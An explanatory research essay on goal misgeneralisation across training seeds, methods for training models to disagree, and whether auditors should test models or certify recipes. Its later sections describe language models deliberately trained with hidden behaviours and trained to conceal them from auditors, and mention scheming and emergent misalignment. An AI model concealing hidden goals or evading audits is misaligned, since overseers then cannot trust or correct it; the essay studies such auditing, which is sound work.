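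Even an accurate estimate of the share of seeds that lead to each goal may not help much in predicting a single run. If 30% of seeds produce agents that go for the gem, the best guess for any one run is that its agent won't, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. If the seeds split evenly, the guess is no better than a coin toss. The share predicts a single run fairly reliably only when nearly all seeds lead to the same goal, and even then the prediction is wrong for the exceptions.

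### Forecasting the shares

Researchers can estimate how available each cue is, for example by checking which cues can be decoded from an untrained network. Several such estimates have correctly ranked how much trained networks rely on each cue, but nobody seems to have used one to predict the share of seeds that will learn each goal. In the symmetry-breaking example, modest changes to the assumptions changed this share enormously, which suggests why predicting it is hard.

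Researchers can estimate the chance of each outcome without a theory by running a pilot. They train many copies with different seeds, count the outcomes, and assume that the next run will come from the same mixture. The 278 pretraining runs by Yang and Park can serve as a pilot. Fifteen of them generalised well after fine-tuning, so another run of the same recipe has about a 5% chance of doing so (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 9%).

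A pilot is reliable only for the recipe it used. In the maze, changing the backgrounds changed how many agents preferred the red line to the gem. The learning rate may matter too. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared the internal activity of networks trained on the same photographs with different starting weights and learning rates. The networks formed distinct clusters, and the optimisation settings largely determined which cluster a network fell into. A developer who saves money by running pilots on a smaller model, or with a faster learning rate, may be measuring how often agents learn each goal under a different recipe.

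### Predicting a run from its starting weights

In a few small networks, theorists can predict part of the result before training begins. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 23. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of waves with 11 different frequencies across the 23 possible inputs, and training leaves a wave with just one of those frequencies. The paper proves, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron. The one that comes to dominate starts out largest, and its waves in the neuron's input and output weights start out closest to alignment.

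One can predict from the seed which frequency each neuron will learn, but the assignment hardly affects the network's behaviour. With 512 neurons, the network ends up covering all 11 frequencies and adds correctly, whichever neuron learns which.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) predicts which solution a whole network will reach. The networks it studies have many solutions with zero error, and in the noise-free equations a network converges to the one closest to its starting point. Applying this rule to any later point on the path gives the same solution, so a checkpoint predicts the result as well as the starting weights do.

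Real training is noisy because the order of the data also affects the outcome. In Yang and Park's experiments, success depended on the pairing of starting weights and data order, so a forecaster would need to know both. Someone who knows both can always find the outcome by running the training, but that saves no work.

### Predicting a run partway through

Yang and Park checked whether anything about a pretrained model predicted how it would generalise after fine-tuning. The table shows how much the odds improve for models that score in the best tenth on each measure.

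| What the forecaster knows | Share of models that later generalise well |
|---|---|
| Only the recipe | 5% (15 of 278) |
| The model is in the best tenth by pretraining loss | 7% (2 of 27) |
| The model is in the best tenth on a probe of its internal activity | About 25% (7 of roughly 28) |

The probe is a linear model fitted to the network's internal activity, and it needs only one pass through the network. It raises the odds of picking a good model about fivefold, which could be very useful to someone choosing which of many models to fine-tune. But about three quarters of the models it picks still fail, and it misses eight of the 15 good ones.

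A fine-tuned model's accuracy on familiar examples also gives a clue to how well it generalises. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation between the two was 0.51. When the researchers added a penalty that limited how fast the model's internal activity could change, accuracy on familiar examples ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the correlation rose to 0.67. Yang and Park's explanation is that a model with a poor internal map can normally fit the new task by reshaping the map, and the penalty makes this harder.

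These forecasts predict accuracy, not goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers should look for signs of outlier behaviour early in the training of frontier models, but report preferences only for fully trained agents. Nobody knows how early in training an agent's preference for the green channel can be detected.

### Predicting one test from another

A finished agent's behaviour in one test can help predict its behaviour in another. In the maze, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The typical error of such a forecast is still about two thirds as large as the error from guessing the average every time.

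How well one test predicts another depends on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained networks with different seeds and measured, on two test sets, how often it could prove that a tiny change to the input would not change a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the two results had a correlation of at least 0.966, which cuts the typical forecasting error by about three-quarters. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, which cuts the error by only 5%. Researchers can't assume that a related test will be informative, and checking whether it is takes many training runs.

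### Which questions will a fine-tuned model answer harmfully?

Two studies from 2026 try to predict emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, each with 32 billion weights, on data such as risky financial advice or insecure code. Their forecasts used either 1,414 everyday questions or 320 questions about harmful topics. The fine-tuned model answered each question 50 or 100 times, and another language model scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

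The forecast used the model as it was before this fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded its activity as it read each question and reduced this to 150 numbers by comparing it with 150 random directions. They fitted a linear regression to predict the harmlessness scores from these numbers. On questions not used to fit it, the regression accounted for 22–52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16–21 points, compared with 24–27 points for guessing the average.

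So a model's state before fine-tuning contains some information about where it will go wrong. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to the fine-tuned model's scores, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it on some questions before forecasting the rest. The regression also predicts differences between questions, not between runs. They didn't compare seeds, so their results don't show whether a second seed would produce a model that fails on the same questions.

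### A straight line from familiar to unfamiliar questions

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that holds across many fine-tuned models. They trained five language models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give either unsafe or sycophantic (overly agreeable) answers on one topic, such as medicine. They then measured how often each model gave such answers on that topic and on others, such as home repairs.

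Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues straighten it with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. The table uses an invented line with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6.

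| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Predicted unsafe answers on the new topic |
|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 97.7% | 76% |

Results from the five models and many training settings fell close to the same line for each pair of topics. In all 14 pairs in the main analysis, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. To test the lines as forecasts, the researchers fitted them to four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, the line predicted less accurately than the held-out model's own average would have.

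Which layers are updated can affect how far unsafe behaviour spreads beyond the training topic. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models in which they updated only the last three layers with models in which they updated only the first three. They paired models that gave unsafe answers on the training topic about equally often, and at least half the time. On other topics, the models with updated last layers had a median unsafe rate 28 points lower. A forecaster who knew only the rate on the training topic could not have predicted this difference.

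Neither language-model study predicts differences between seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues list only one seed, 0, in their training settings, so the points along each line represent different models and recipes. The wide range of settings also partly explains the close fit. The learning rate varied by a factor of a million, so some models probably learned almost nothing and others learned the behaviour fully. Two seeds of one recipe would probably differ much less, and an error of 10 points could hide the difference.

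Even a perfect line might not help when the seed matters most. Maze agents with different seeds almost all reach the yellow line in training, so a line fitted to their training scores would give them all the same forecast, but they pursue different objects when the cues conflict. Researchers could easily check whether language models behave the same way by fine-tuning one model 20 times, changing only the seed. Each run's rate on the training topic would predict its rate elsewhere only if the runs fell along the fitted line, not above and below it.

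### Does the path through training matter?

AI safety researchers have long argued about whether a theory of the training setup could be enough to predict which goal a run will produce. Hebbar and Hubinger framed the question in terms of path dependence, the degree to which early accidents in a run shape the final model, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on the same solution, and a good theory of which solutions training prefers would predict it. If it is high, someone has to examine the particular run.

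Hebbar and Hubinger asked separately whether a model's state midway through training predicts its final state and whether one run predicts another. They suspected that a training recipe with one kind of predictability would tend to lack the other, but left this open. In a talk from the same year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger allowed that both could hold at once. A forecaster could use mid-training checkpoints if the first kind holds, and other runs if the second does.

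| | Other runs predict the result | Other runs don't predict the result |
|---|---|---|
| **An early check predicts the result** | Either pilot runs or an early check will do | The developer must examine this run, but can do so early |
| **An early check doesn't predict the result** | Only theory or pilot runs can help in advance | Only the finished model reveals its goal |

Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic memorises its examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the exact method. If every run ends at the same method, the earlier memorisation seems not to matter. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. If so, theorists could largely ignore the path that training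 takes.

Newer evidence from Zhang and colleagues supports the same view. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, hoping to find a solution that fitted the advice equally well but was less harmful on other topics. Among pairs of runs where the run with the better alignment score also had the lower training loss, the largest gap in alignment scores was 14 points with 24 questions about harmful topics but only 1.5 with all 320, so most of the apparent difference was noise. The schedules seemed to lead to much the same solution. The study covers one model and one dataset, and all the runs started from the same pretrained weights.

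On the other side, Hubinger points to reinforcement learning, where identical setups often give very different scores, and to the 100 copies of BERT that differed in how much they relied on shared words. One reply to Hebbar and Hubinger describes a small network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for only the first 100 steps. The penalty still affected the network's decisions 5,000 steps later. But the penalty is a change to the training recipe rather than the seed, and another commenter objected that the path training takes doesn't matter in practice if nearly all seeds lead to the same result. The objection seems right for forecasting what a seed will do, because a recipe can give the same result with every seed even if a deliberate change to it would easily alter that result.

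The grokking example is also weaker than it looks. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies already compete, in a rougher form, while the network is memorising. Later training mostly removes noise and refines what the neurons have learned. The network learns the same method in every run, but which neuron does what probably depends on its starting weights. Path dependence may therefore be low for some properties of a network and high for others.

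The BERT models suggest the same about behaviour. Testing any one of them would have been enough to predict how the others handled passive sentences, but not sentences with swapped subjects. The question of whether neural network training as a whole is path dependent is therefore probably too broad. Another reply to Hebbar and Hubinger recommends asking it about one training process at a time, and the BERT results suggest also asking it about one behaviour at a time.

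The path training takes might also matter less than either side assumes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith notes that arguments about the path may be irrelevant if training in effect compares whole kinds of model directly and favours one of them.

### An experiment that could settle it for the maze

Researchers could answer the question for the maze agents by branching their training runs. They would train 20 agents on the yellow line with black backgrounds and save each one at five points during training. They would continue training from each saved copy four times, with new levels and new random moves each time, then test the finished agents on a choice between a red line and a green line. The 400 continuations would take at most 11 days on one graphics processor.

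| Result | What it would mean at that point in training |
|---|---|
| Continuations of the same agent agree, but different agents' continuations differ | The run has already settled its preference, so examining it could work |
| Continuations of the same agent differ as much as unrelated agents do | Later randomness still decides, so only the shares are predictable |
| Nearly all continuations prefer the same line | The recipe decides, so theory or a few pilot runs would be enough |

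Comparing the five save points would show when the preference becomes fixed. The researchers should also run the red-against-green test on the saved copies themselves, because a preference could be settled before the agent can show it, for example while it still bumps into walls. If all the runs continued from a saved copy ended with the same preference, but the copy's own test didn't predict it, the deciding information would already be in the copy's weights. A probe of its internal activity might then find the preference sooner than a test of its behaviour.

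## Can training be made to produce the alternative goals on purpose?

Researchers can force a set of models to find different solutions to the same training data. This has worked fairly well for image and text classifiers, usually when the researchers also had examples in which the cues disagree. There is much less evidence that it works for agents. Still, a developer who can't predict which goal a run will produce could use it to list the candidate goals and test for each one.

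Retraining with new seeds can reveal alternative goals, but it mostly produces the goals that the training recipe already favours. Finding another agent like Agent-439 could take over a thousand runs, and an agent that follows a cue much less available than its rival might never appear.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested ordinary retraining on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one tile was enough to determine the label. They trained 32 networks at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several standard regularisation methods. Every network used only the handwritten digit and scored no better than chance on the other three tiles.

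### Two heads that must not depend on each other

The best-known method for producing alternatives is probably DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their running example, the photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network could label every one correctly by using either the animal or the background.

DivDis starts with one network that has several output layers, called heads, which share everything below them. Training pushes every head to label the photographs correctly. By itself this would give several copies of the same solution, so Lee and colleagues add a second set of photographs, without labels, in which the cues come apart. They then penalise each pair of heads for the mutual information between their answers on this second set:

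L_MI(f₁, f₂) = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) · p(ŷ₂) )

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers, and D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution is how often each pair of answers occurs, and the second is how often it would occur if the answers were independent. The penalty is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help guess the other's.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers, and head 1 classifies by background. The table gives the penalty for four possible versions of head 2.

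| Head 2 | How often the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also follows the background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always gives the opposite answer to head 1 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Follows the animal | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 |

The second row is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence and not agreement. A head that reverses every answer disagrees completely with head 1 but still uses the background. The last row is a loophole, since a head that ignores the photograph is independent of everything. To close it, they add a term that keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y), for which they suggest the proportions in the training data:

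L_reg(f) = D_KL( p(ŷ) ‖ p(y) )

The full loss adds up the three parts, where L_xent is the usual labelling error and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties:

loss = Σ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

In a simple example with two cues, the heads first learned nearly the same solution and then moved apart.

Someone then has to choose a head. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, ask for labels on the top few (16 in most of their experiments), and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. A photograph of a cow in the desert would rank near the top. When they combined a digit and a vehicle in each image, a single label was enough. Sometimes no new label is needed, because a heatmap shows that one head responds to the digit and the other to the vehicle, and a person who knows the task can pick the right head.

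### How well it works

Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from several standard training sets, so that a shortcut predicted the label perfectly. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where it was lowest.

| Task | Shortcut | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
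| Mouth open or closed | Lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Two networks trained independently on the bird task scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick between them raised the score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network relied on the bird. This is the clearest evidence that changing the seed is a poor substitute for training the models to differ.

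The comparison with ordinary training is a little unfair, because DivDis also learned from unlabelled photographs in which birds and backgrounds were mixed. But other methods that had access to the same kind of photographs still scored lower. With only four labelled examples, DivDis beat two methods that adjusted a network using 128. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, and the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

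The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which a network can learn to detect instead. For patients without a drain, AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Disagreement instead of independence

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another, in a method called D-BAT. The first model trains normally. The second also has to fit the training data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled example:

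penalty = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and the term in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers. If both models are 90% sure of the same class, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If they are 90% sure of opposite classes, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

They prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled examples are spread evenly over the combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training. In that case, a second model that minimises the loss uses only shape.

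In an experiment close to the proof's setting, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. Ordinary training scored 12.3%, near the 10% expected from guessing, and the better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. D-BAT also helped when the unlabelled images showed different objects from the test, though sometimes much less. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, it scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images contained cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they contained frogs, cats and other things.

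DivDis and D-BAT look similar but need different unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the intended cue agree. Working out the penalty for a second model that follows shape when the first follows colour, as the designer hopes, shows why this share matters.

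| Unlabelled images in which colour and shape agree | D-BAT's penalty on the shape model | DivDis's penalty on the shape model |
|---|---|---|
| None | As low as possible | As high as possible |
| Half | Substantial | Zero |
| All | As high as possible | As high as possible |

When the cues always conflict, the shape model always contradicts the colour model, so DivDis penalises it because its answers can be predicted exactly from the colour model's. When the cues agree in half the images, the two models agree half the time, which DivDis rewards but D-BAT doesn't. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with each method losing up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mixture of images wasn't the one that suited it best. Changing the strength of the penalty or the number of models didn't make up the loss.

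### Comparing what the models are sensitive to

The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* needs no unlabelled examples during training. It compares models by their input gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models, the penalty at a training example h is the dot product of their gradients:

δ = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Suppose an input has two numbers, one for colour and one for shape. A model that outputs the colour number has the input gradient (1, 0), and a model that outputs the shape number has (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, whereas the dot product for two colour models is 1. Penalising the dot product therefore pushes the models towards different parts of the input, even if colour and shape never conflict in the training examples.

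The weakness is that an image has thousands of parts, so two models can be sensitive to different pixels while relying on what a person would consider the same cue. Teney and colleagues had this problem in *Predicting is not Understanding*, where they replaced the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. With this constraint alone, each model relied on one or a few isolated pixels, and even with 32 models, none learned to use anything other than the handwritten digit.

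Their solution is a second constraint based on what natural images look like. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, and together they form what mathematicians call a manifold. Teney and colleagues learn an approximation of it from unlabelled images and penalise the distance between a model's input gradient and its projection onto the manifold:

L_manifold = ‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖²

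A model can then no longer satisfy the first constraint by responding to a change that never occurs in real images. The next table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile of the four-part images, averaged over the tiles.

| Method | Models trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Independent gradients only | 8 | 63.0% |
| Independent gradients only | 1,024 | 71.9% |
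| Independent gradients and manifold | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned separately | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training directly on images in which only one tile gives the label | | 85.5% |

So eight models can nearly match networks that learn directly from the answer. However, the unlabelled images that defined the manifold included the test images, which contain all combinations of the four tiles, so this method also used examples in which the cues disagree, though less directly than DivDis or D-BAT. It also did worse than DivDis on the tumour images, at 82.5%.

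### Has anyone tried this with agents?

Reinforcement learning has its own tradition of training for variety, but the variety is usually in how an agent behaves during training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train one network that can act in several ways, depending on a number z that it receives at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator q, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

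reward = r + α · [return is within ε of the best] · ( log q(z | s) − log p(z) )

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets a bonus for being recognisable only when it is also doing the task well. With five equally likely values of z, the bonus (before multiplying by α) is 1.61 in a state that identifies z with certainty and 0 in a state that reveals nothing about z. When the environment changes, for example because an obstacle blocks the usual path, the agent tries each behaviour for one episode and keeps the best.

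This bonus would probably not produce agents with each of the different goals in the yellow-line maze. Agents with either goal behave the same way in the training mazes, so the discriminator can't tell them apart, and the bonus would reward different routes to the line instead. To separate the goals, the agents need some experience of mazes where the goals conflict, just as the classifiers need photographs of cows on sand.

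The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to listing the alternative goals. The researchers trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end, where "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin.

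The researchers suggest showing a person one high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and asking which is right. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
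| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent got the coin only slightly more often than one that always moves right, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it seems to have been pursuing the coin.

But the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also a proprietary algorithm of the company that ran the test, so outsiders can't easily check how it produced exactly the two useful candidates. The paper gives one score per agent and doesn't report how much scores vary between seeds.

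A simpler solution, where possible, is to reward the agent for the intended goal in levels where the goals conflict. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to seek coins anywhere. The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assumes a reliable reward for the intended goal in such levels, though they warn that a reward function may be wrong in these rare cases. ACE needs the levels too, but it replaces the reward with one question to a person at the end. This could be an advantage when someone can recognise the right goal but can't write a rule for it.

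A limited search found no version of these methods from 2025 or 2026 for language models, or for reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. The closest result is from the sentence task of Lee and colleagues. It seems natural to give a reward model several heads, train them all on the same human judgements, and ask people about the answers on which the heads disagree most. It is unknown whether the heads would learn different goals or only respond to different details of wording.

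### What the list can miss

These methods find only alternatives that behave differently on the unlabelled examples. For example, unlabelled mazes with a blue line and a yellow gem would not separate agents that use the red channel from agents that use the green one, because both detect only the gem. The unlabelled examples can also introduce a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if these examples look different enough from the training data, the second model can detect which set an image belongs to. It could then copy the first model on training images and contradict it on all the others, without learning a new cue.

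Developers also have to choose the number of models in advance. With the four-tile images, Lee and colleagues found that two heads did worse than four on most tiles, but a developer who doesn't know how many cues there are can't choose the right number. Adding more doesn't reliably help, since Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two models in their tasks, and DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew towards 64.

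They also prove that a long list of models that all disagree can still be useless. For a small example, take four unlabelled images that should all get the label A. The following seven models give these answers:

BBBB, AABB, BBAA, ABAB, BABA, ABBA, BAAB

Any two of the seven agree on at most two of the four images, so the set is as diverse as a disagreement rule could require, yet none of them gets more than half the images right. The number of possible answer patterns doubles with each extra image, so no practical list could cover them all.

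In practice these methods do much better than this because the network is still biased towards some solutions. Benoit and colleagues found that the alternatives from both methods fit the network's inductive bias, so changing the network changes the alternatives. In one experiment they kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two kinds of network on two sets of unlabelled images.

| Network | First unlabelled set | Second unlabelled set |
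|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 77.0% |

The two sets were designed to produce this reversal, so the numbers show how large the effect can be rather than its usual size. On two standard benchmarks, the second-best choice of network did 10–20 points worse than the best, and no single network was best on both. Forcing models to differ therefore favors some solutions over others. It seems to find the next easiest solutions for a given network, so it could still miss an intended goal that is hard for that network to learn.

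Even if the right model is on the list, picking it out takes information that the training data don't contain. Benoit and colleagues, and Teney and colleagues in *Predicting is not Understanding*, report the accuracy of the best model, which assumes that someone has already identified it. On the tumour images, the model that did best at one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best at another. But a small labelled sample may be enough to choose a model. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the test hospital, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on this sample almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest.

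### Possible is not the same as likely

Finding an alternative is also little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. On the bird task, DivDis found a head that relied mostly on the bird, but the ordinary networks scored 7.0% on their worst combination, so they evidently relied on the background. Relying on the bird fits the training data, but a new seed would probably almost never lead to that solution.

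Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the share of all possible models that fit the data but give different answers elsewhere. They suggest that the number of models that train successfully under their constraints could indicate it. That number would measure how many solutions are available but, like the size of a basin of attraction, it wouldn't give the share of seeds that reach each one, especially since the constraints deliberately change how training proceeds.

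It therefore makes sense to use both approaches. A developer could first train a few models to disagree with each other and collect the situations in which they disagree most. These would make good conflict tests that nobody had thought of. The developer could then run a pilot with those tests to count how many agents pursue each goal, using only ordinary agents because the models trained to disagree only suggest what to look for. In the maze, this approach might have led researchers to try a green line from the start.

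## Should an auditor test each trained model or certify the training recipe?

An auditor probably needs to do both, because each kind of evidence is hard to interpret without the other. A model audit shows that one set of weights passed a particular set of tests. A recipe certificate claims that at most some small share of a training procedure's runs produce a bad goal. An auditor can test a model without knowing how it was trained, and can certify a recipe without seeing the model that a company later deploys.

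Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour might be true of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but stop being true if someone retrained the model with a different seed. An auditor who had tested Agent-3472, which preferred the yellow gem to a green line, would have been wrong to expect the same preference from Agent-3016. An audit result still applies if the developer deploys exactly the tested weights, because the seed has no further effect once training is finished. It may not apply to a new run or a later version.

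Certifying the recipe has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show whether a particular agent is an exception. Agent-439 was the only one of its kind among the 512 white-line agents. A certificate that put the rate of such agents below 2% would have been accurate, but it would not have helped someone who had deployed Agent-439.

### How much is a pass worth?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of seeds lead to a bad proxy goal, and an audit catches 80% of the models with that goal and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The table shows what happens on average in 10,000 training runs.

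| | Fail the audit | Pass the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the bad goal | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Models with the intended goal | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,350 models that pass, 40 are bad (0.43%). Of the 650 that fail, 160 are bad (25%). Deploying only models that pass makes a bad deployment nearly five times less likely, but three quarters of the rejected models are fine.

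The 2% is a property of the recipe, so we can't estimate it by testing a single model. If we change only the recipe, passing the same audit is much weaker evidence.

| Seeds that lead to the bad goal | Models that pass | Chance that a passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.5% | 0.43% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 17% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 65% |

A pilot can estimate that share, but only by auditing each model, so errors in the audit distort the count. In the example 6.5% of models fail, which is more than three times the true rate of bad goals. An auditor who knows the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate a can correct the share of failures f:

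bad share = (f − a) / (c − a)

This gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. But when bad goals are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 650 failures would give an estimate of only 0.7%.

### Audits where someone knows the answer

To measure how often audits catch a bad goal, researchers need to know the goal in advance, so they deliberately train a model to have one. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three of the teams found it. Such an audit can therefore succeed, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model.

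Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrated it and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when questioned, using two methods, one of which also penalised answers that gave it away.

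The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well overall. One that pushed the activity in a direction associated with honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

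The next table applies these catch rates to the earlier example, still assuming that 2% of seeds are bad and that the test wrongly flags 5% of good models.

| How the agent investigated | Runs in which it found the behaviour | Chance that a passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% | 1.4% |
| Chat with the best tool | 58.0% | 0.9% |
| Best tool, on the easiest group of models | 86.6% | 0.3% |

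On these assumptions, a pass from the chat-only agent barely improves on the 2% that a developer would assume without any audit.

Several features of the experiment make these rates a poor guide to a real audit. The agent knew there was something to find, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate, which the example shows is just as important. On the other hand, 25,000 tokens is a small budget, and a team of people with weeks to work might do much better.

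The averages also combine results that vary widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had held with the model, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who used both approaches would probably miss fewer behaviours than one who used either alone.

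The catch rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The 86.6% in the table is for models that learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure. For models that learned from example conversations and had the stricter training, the gains from the best tool largely disappeared. So an auditor can't assume that a catch rate measured on one recipe holds for another.

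Nobody knows how much the seed affects how hard a model is to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model for each of the 56 combinations of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. A second model with the same behaviour and a different seed could be easier or harder to audit.

It is also unclear whether planted behaviours resemble proxy goals that arise by accident. A maze agent's goal should be easier to find because the agent was not trained to conceal it. But nobody wrote documents describing its goal either. The maze agents that preferred the green line looked normal until someone tested them with one, so the hard part was thinking of the right test.

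### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails the audit might keep training new ones with different seeds until one passes. In the worked example, the model that finally passes has a 0.43% chance of being bad, the same as one that passes on the first try, because each run is a fresh draw from the same recipe.

Whether a second audit would help depends on why the first one missed those models. If the 40 bad models among the 9,350 passed by luck, a second audit would catch 32 of them, and the chance that a remaining model is bad would fall to 0.09%. If they passed because the tests contain no situation in which their goal conflicts with the intended one, all 40 would pass again, and the chance would stay at about 0.45%. The developer therefore can't remove this second kind of bad model by retraining and repeating the same audit, however many times they do it.

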